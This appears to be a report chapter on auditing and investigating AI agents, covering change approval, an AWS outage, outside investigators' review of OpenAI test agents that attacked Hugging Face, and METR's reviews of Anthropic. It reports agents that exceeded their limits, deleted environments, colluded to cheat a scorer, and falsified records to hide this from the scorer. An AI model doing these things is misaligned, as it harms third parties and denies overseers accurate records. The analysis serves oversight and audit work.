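Small changes can add up. Suppose ten edits each lower the agent's success rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 95% to 90%. Comparing each version with the one before it would probably miss such small drops, but comparing the latest version with the one the auditor tested could reveal the total. The shop should keep the audited version available for as long as its supplier allows, and give the audit's conclusion an expiry date in any case.

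A change to one agent can also affect the agents that rely on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording these dependencies and blocking every agent downstream of one that fails validation. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. This shows how far a single failure can reach, though the result follows directly from the blocking rule and how they connected the agents.

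### Do approval boards make releases safer?

Many companies send significant changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that made the change. Supporters expect these boards to reduce failed releases. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested this belief by surveying almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. It sorted them into four performance groups by how often their teams released software, how long changes took to go live, how often changes failed and how long repairs took.

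Respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported its theory that extra approvals slow teams down and lead them to release larger, riskier batches. Respondents who knew which steps a change had to go through for approval were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

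Two of the four measures behind the figure of 2.6 concern speed, so a board that only delayed releases would push a team towards the lowest group without causing any failures. The failures may also have led to the boards, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Only 12% of respondents, or about 120 people, were in the lowest group, and DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts.

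*Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports a similar pattern and concludes that approval by an outside body is worse than having no approval process. Forsgren and Humble also worked on the 2019 survey, so this is not independent confirmation. The correlations give a company good reason to doubt that a board will prevent failures, but they don't show that boards cause failures, so the book's conclusion is too strong.

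DORA recommends review by a teammate, supported by automated tests, and leaves boards to coordinate teams and weigh business risks. This division suits the refund agent well. A colleague and a test suite can judge a reworded sentence in the agent's instructions better than a committee can, while managers should decide how much the agent may pay without approval. But a colleague learns less from reading an agent's instructions than from reading code, so the tests matter more than they did for the teams DORA surveyed.

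### When agents make the changes

Coding agents now write many of the changes that people used to write. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's finding that people who use AI more report higher effectiveness but also less stable software delivery. This is again a correlation, and coding agents have improved a great deal since the survey.

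Amazon has been at the centre of a public argument about such changes. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let its coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a second person to review what they did.

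Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

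These accounts are largely compatible. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion whether an engineer or the agent attempted it, so Amazon is right that access control failed. The agent is still relevant, because an engineer working by hand might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

The argument resumed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times' report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed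 bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports two Amazon outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to that outage. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

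NDTV also reports that Amazon introduced stricter rules for about 335 critical systems for 90 days. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both can be true, since the reported rules cover every change to those systems, with or without AI.

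A rule for all changes is also better than one limited to AI-written code, which would have missed the case Amazon acknowledges, where the AI tool gave advice but wrote no code. If, as reported, the 5 March change bypassed the approval process, more reviewers would not have helped, but software that blocks any release without a recorded approval would have stopped it.

Agents also make it less obvious who wrote a change. Suppose an engineer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent raises the refund limit to 500 euros to make it pass. If the engineer approves the change herself, only one person has looked at it, and she is judging work she requested. The shop should treat the engineer and the agent together as the author and require approval from somebody else. A second agent can look for errors first, but it shouldn't replace that person. The coding agent's account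 should have no permission to approve or release changes.

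## What can outside investigators establish after an incident?

When permissions, monitoring and change control fail to stop an agent, someone has to work out what it did and why. The organisation that ran the agent usually holds most of the evidence, and the findings may reflect badly on it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside investigators examine its records, and their published account is detailed enough to show how much such an inquiry can establish.

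These were internal test runs, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that its production harness and instructions made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

It is a much better guide to investigating an agent. The investigators had to reconstruct events from traces and messages, as an auditor of the refund agent would. The organisation under investigation supplied these records. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to the public.

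### From impossible tasks to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret text. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

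OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board, got online and shared what they learned. Many already had a way to produce the secret text, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they obtained the text, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

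Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to examine its test runs. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Comparing their records showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

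Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using one, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

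### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. They published their answers on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
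| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks that told them to use only the specified flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and attacked on 11 July |
| How did they reason? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group cheat |
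| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from the automated scorer; evidence that they tried to deceive people was weaker |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible and drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked for the question about the test itself. It is a reasonable question, and OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks support the answer.

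The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 traces, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis.

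OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators therefore put a statement at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any audit that deals with trade secrets, because readers learn whether the investigators think an omission matters. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred.

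The agreement left out several subjects:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they attacked
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July.

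Coverage was uneven even within those 18 days. The investigators saw only one trace from the 11 days up to 6 July. OpenAI told them that replacing the affected service on 6 July had erased the earlier messages, and that the investigators weren't missing any critical steps. But OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

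The investigators' remit did not include why nobody stopped the run on 27 June, which may be the question another company could learn most from. An auditor who examined the refund agent with the same remit could report that it had paid a fraudster, but not whether the shop's staff had seen an alert and ignored it.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the traces covered. OpenAI had first selected about 285 traces by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like this can easily miss agents that helped in ways nobody thought to look for.

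On their second visit, the outside investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the 285 traces held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, before this visit, but had offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the check, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 traces, some of which they already had. The traces came from a simple search for every ExploitGym trace from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board.

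They then repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked six more to an agent in the set, and failed to find an author for one. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its counts is slightly wrong.)

Of the 100 sampled messages, 99 had a known author, which suggests that the set included nearly all the agents that used the board. The true share of messages with a known author could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. The 93 exact matches suggest that the traces preserved most of what those agents did, with a plausible range of about 86% to 97%. Some traces ended too early, and others lost activity when an agent's working environment reset.

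The shop could test the refund agent's traces in the same way, by taking a sample of 100 of the agent's emails from the mail server and looking in the traces for the run that sent each one. If it found runs for only 30 of them, it would know that most of the traces were missing.

But tracing messages from one board can't reveal an agent that never used it. The investigators found that some agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less. An AI agent did the tracing, with instructions to try creative methods when a search failed. Those instructions make missed matches less likely but could produce false ones.

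### Missing times and false entries

The traces gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 10 and 14:20 at step 30, for example, they would place step 20 at 14:10. But if step 11 had taken 15 minutes, step 20 would actually have happened at about 14:17.

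They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another close by. The method is accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents joined the attack, but not always enough to show which of two agents discovered something first.

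False entries are a more serious problem. At least 96 traces, or about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. In one, a test command should have returned one word, but the trace shows another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their traces.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. An AI classifier found the 96 cases but missed others the investigators already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. Successful falsification might not be visible in a trace. The investigators argue that agents would have needed to progress from crude tests to perfect concealment, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. This argument is sensible but weaker than a comparison with a log the agents couldn't reach.

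OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with the account of Wijk and colleagues, who found false results in the traces that OpenAI gave them. The two may be describing different logs. OpenAI may also mean that no agent changed a stored log, which could be true even if the log accurately recorded a false result. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the question remains open.

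The message board is also somewhat uncertain evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to edit or delete messages fairly easily. The investigators saw no successful deletion and thought that agents had little reason to try. But they had no traces from those last days, because the period OpenAI chose ended on 13 July. This gap weakened the evidence even for events within that period, since agents could have changed the earlier messages later.

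### AI analysts that made mistakes

Most of the 1,300 traces were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average were three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them all. The investigators gave most of this work to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only a small part of it.

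The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human investigator would be unlikely to accept approval from accomplices as an excuse.

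The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them, and they weren't confident that they would have noticed deception. Using a different developer's model for part of the analysis would have been a useful but imperfect check.

Some results also depended heavily on how the investigators worded a question. With a strict definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records. Earlier estimates with looser definitions came to about 50%. The investigators ran twelve automated searches over all the traces but had little time to read the results of three, including one for agents that evaded security checks.

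Outside investigators' findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The messages, the traces and Hugging Face's own investigation all support the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, so it is well established. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence is mostly written reasoning that AI analysts selected. Findings that something did not happen are the weakest. For example, no agent seems to have warned a person about the attack, but the classifier used to look for warnings may have missed one.

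Nobody could test the explanations by running the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed one of the usual ways to confirm the cause of a software fault.

### A short leash or a good precedent?

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It chose the dates, selected the initial evidence, controlled access to its systems and could delete passages from the report. The investigators could examine the agents' conduct closely, but they had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conduct.

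They also acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiations over redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators nevertheless consider the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI gave them access eight days after it disclosed its role, while its own inquiry was still under way. It shared more than a thousand unredacted traces, invited them back twice and helped them find gaps in their evidence. The report also describes the restrictions, so readers can judge them.

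Both views are right about part of the case. The completeness check shows how much the investigators gained from OpenAI's cooperation. After the second visit, they could prove that most of the relevant activity was missing, but only OpenAI could supply it. During the third visit, they discovered that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have been based on about 30% of the activity and might have lacked one of its most important findings.

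The access given to the investigators is a better precedent than the terms attached to it. A company could improve on those terms by letting investigators choose the dates, decide how to search for traces, and examine how staff responded to earlier alerts. It could still remove details to protect trade secrets, under the same kind of disclosure statement.

### More incidents in September

OpenAI kept searching its records after the report came out. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company had disclosed six more cases and was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

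Later that month, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the review found agents had got around access controls, used exposed credentials, sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and posted unwanted material on other organisations' websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". The review was still under way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

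The August investigation excluded some questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Within a month, OpenAI's own disclosures showed that it was.

People outside the company made some of the discoveries. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the work of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded. Neither these researchers nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack.

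OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its August report, which describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. The researchers said the probing seemed to go further than this. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had detected the behaviour in May. Earlier detection alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the run continue.

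In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found it. A company that checks only its own records can miss incidents that are visible from outside. After an incident with the refund agent, the shop should therefore also ask its payment company, email provider and affected customers what they saw.

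### Software reviews and air accident investigations

After a serious outage, a software company usually holds a post-incident review. The engineers involved reconstruct the timeline, look for causes and agree on repairs. Many companies avoid blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment are less likely to describe their mistakes. The company controls the evidence and decides whether to share the findings with outsiders.

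OpenAI's technical report is a published review of this kind, and it covers much of what the outside investigators could not. It discloses the 27 June decision and the earlier message boards. It also describes fixes, including a rule for the most serious alerts from the monitor that reads models' reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

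OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not check this claim. An attack is also easier to detect in old records when the monitor's designers already know about it.

Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and it doesn't need the airline's invitation. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, an independent federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), conducts these investigations.

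| | Company's own software review | METR and Redwood's investigation | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the evidence? | The company | OpenAI, which supplied copies | The NTSB, which can also demand records |
| Who sets the scope? | The company | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | The NTSB |
| What does the company under investigation do? | Carries out the review | Supplies data, answers questions and comments on drafts | Provides experts who work under the NTSB's direction |
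| Who controls publication? | The company | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The NTSB, within legal limits |

Air accident investigators also rely on the companies they investigate, since few people understand an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. The manufacturer's experts help gather facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. It also keeps some material private. For example, US law bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

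The NTSB can investigate how an airline's management contributed to a crash, including any warnings that nobody acted on. An investigator with the same powers at OpenAI could have asked the staff who handled the alert on 27 June what they knew, who could have stopped the run, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been. Airliners also carry protected recorders, and regulators specify what these must record, whereas OpenAI's investigators had to estimate the time of almost every action.

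Thorough investigations by the NTSB often take a year or two to produce a final report, and an AI company may release several new models in that time. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, published four weeks after agreeing on their questions. Because of the delay, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about a month, and it issues urgent safety recommendations when it finds a danger that can't wait. An independent investigator of AI incidents could do the same.

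## Who does the auditing, and how independent is it?

The NTSB can demand an airline's records, but most people who check AI agents see only what someone agrees to show them. The table compares six kinds of checker for the refund agent. A business customer's auditor works for a company that buys an agent. For example, the shop could send an auditor to the firm that supplied its harness.

| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to | What they can stop |
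|---|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the agent | Everything the shop records, as it happens | The head of customer service | One refund or the whole agent, at once |
| A separate QA or risk team | Settings, test results and traces | A manager outside customer service | A release, if the shop gives the team a veto |
| Internal audit | Any of the shop's records, usually afterwards | The board or the owners | Nothing directly; it reports and the board decides |
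| A business customer's auditor | What the contract allows | The customer | The purchase or its renewal |
| An outside auditor | What the terms of the audit allow | The client, and sometimes an accreditation body | A certificate or a favourable opinion |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | The government and the courts | The agent's operation, within its legal powers |

The people who see the most of an agent's work often also have the most to lose from a bad finding. For example, a head of customer service who chose the company's refund agent would have to explain a report that half its refusals were wrong. An internal auditor has less at stake, but usually reviews the agent's actions afterward and can only recommend that someone switch it off.

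A shop with 15 employees won't have an internal audit department, but its accountant, who doesn't report to the head of customer service, could compare the agent's log with the payment records once a month.

### Three kinds of independence

In software, independent verification and validation requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. Technical independence means the reviewers work out for themselves what the software must do, so they don't inherit the developers' misunderstandings. Managerial independence means the reviewers decide what to examine and the developers can't hold back the findings. Financial independence means the developers can't cut the reviewers' budget. NASA has had a separate programme for this work since 1993, under the agency's safety office rather than the projects it checks.

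A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. The shop's QA employee might report to a different manager from the engineer who built the refund agent, but take her test cases from him. If he misread the returns policy, her tests will repeat his mistake. She would have a similar problem if she used the agent's own model to write and grade the tests. An audit firm hired by the agent's vendor can design its own tests but depends on the vendor for its fee.

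### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit in audits of the leading AI developers.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of the model through a programming interface, and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
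| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
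| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Neither auditor could rule out a hidden model or determined fraud. AAL-4 is meant to withstand cheating by a well-funded company, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

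Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. Their dates for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on large investments. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as apparently infeasible.

The paper sets strict rules on independence. An auditor should have no direct financial stake in the company, should keep auditing separate from consulting, and should disclose any ties to the company. People who move between the company and the audit firm should wait before working on the company's audits. The fee must not depend on the result, and no client should provide a large share of the firm's income. An internal audit department is too close to the company to meet these rules on its own. The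 paper also calls for an independent body to inspect the auditors themselves, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organizations that would probably gain work or influence if companies adopted the proposal. The proposal still deserves consideration, but this interest is a reason to ask people outside those organizations whether audits at these levels are worth their cost.

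### What the shop could use

The cost alone rules out a full audit of this kind for the refund agent. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. If the shop makes 70 refunds a day averaging 60 euros, the agent pays out about 1.5 million euros a year, which is too little to justify either price.

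The shop can still borrow the practice of stating assumptions. If a consultant spends two weeks with a test account and the shop's written policies, the report should state that nobody checked whether the test account had the same settings as the live agent. A more thorough auditor would compare the settings, rerun some of the shop's own tests, interview the employees who receive alerts, and match refunds with the payment company's records. That audit would resemble AAL-2, except that an outside company holds some of the best evidence.

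Brundage and colleagues warn against judging an organisation by one of its parts, and this applies to the shop too. The shop might have an excellent audit of its refund agent while an old copy of the agent, with a 2,000-euro limit, is still running for wholesale customers. The auditor would find the copy by starting from the accounts that can issue refunds, as in a permission review.

The same caution applies to the model's developer. The shop cannot inspect how the developer trained or secured the model, so its auditor has to rely on whatever outside reviews of the developer exist.

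### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section arguing that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. Three of the section's eight main claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The section includes a review by Claude, the model family being assessed, so that review is not independent.

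METR published its own assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

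METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It put much less weight on their training or on Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. An auditor could fairly call the refund agent's risk low if it can pay out only 5 euros, even if nobody has tested whether it resists fraud. If the shop then raised the limit to 500 euros, the auditor would have no basis for that rating. Similarly, METR's agreement with Anthropic may not hold for the next model, which is likely to be more capable.

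METR had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that reviewers should see confidential material, even in a lightweight review. METR's review still rested on less evidence than an AAL-1 assessment, in which the auditor also tests the models.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a small staff survey.

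### More access, and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that the six team members received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review began before this arrangement and didn't benefit from it.

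METR published two studies based on the wider access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The other study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

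METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement where it matters most, because much of the redacted evidence, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work. If they publish only a verdict, an AI company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra also thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. This second argument applies less to the refund agent, since an auditor can check whether it refunded more than 200 euros on an order.

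Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

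Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't order its supervisor to leave. The charge that auditors are too close to the companies they audit is harder to settle. METR has published conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic, which counts in its favour, but nobody knows what an investigator with no ties to the company would have written with the same evidence. After their work at OpenAI, METR's investigators also admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgement calls.

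### When the company under audit pays

METR's independence is strongest in its funding. It runs on donations and, according to its page *About METR*, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of those companies' AI for free. Most audit firms are instead paid by the organisations they audit.

An auditor paid by the vendor has a financial reason to soften a harsh report, even if the fee is the same for good and bad results and nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the auditor earns 40,000 euros a year from the vendor and hopes to keep the client for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, its expected cost to the auditor is 0.4 × 200,000 = 80,000 euros, or two years' fees.

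The best evidence on how to change this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to randomly assign 473 plants to the existing system or a reformed one for two years.

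Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also arranged back-checks, in which a second team measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were more accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the reform were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

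Emissions at the plants under the reform also fell, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations overall relative to the other plants. The dirtiest plants had the largest reductions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Adopting only central payment may have a smaller effect.

Back-checks would transfer well to AI agents. Suppose an auditor reports no failures in 300 test conversations, and a second tester runs 300 similar ones on the same version and finds nine. If both had worked equally carefully, the chance that all nine failures would fall in the second set is 0.5^9, or about 0.2%. The discrepancy would justify an inquiry, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the auditor might have graded leniently or used easier cases. A certification body with hundreds of reports could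 also check whether suspiciously many failure rates lie just below the maximum allowed.

AIUC could adopt much of the reform for its AIUC-1 certificate by assigning its accredited auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. Vendors could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, but AIUC itself would still have more than one role.

Other conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce when auditing agents. Smokestack emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, while auditors of agents often disagree about what counts as a failure. Gujarat had many qualified, interchangeable auditors, but a new auditor at a leading AI developer might need weeks to understand its systems. The audit reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could punish plants, and honest reports may change much less if nobody with such power reads them.

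### Insiders and outsiders

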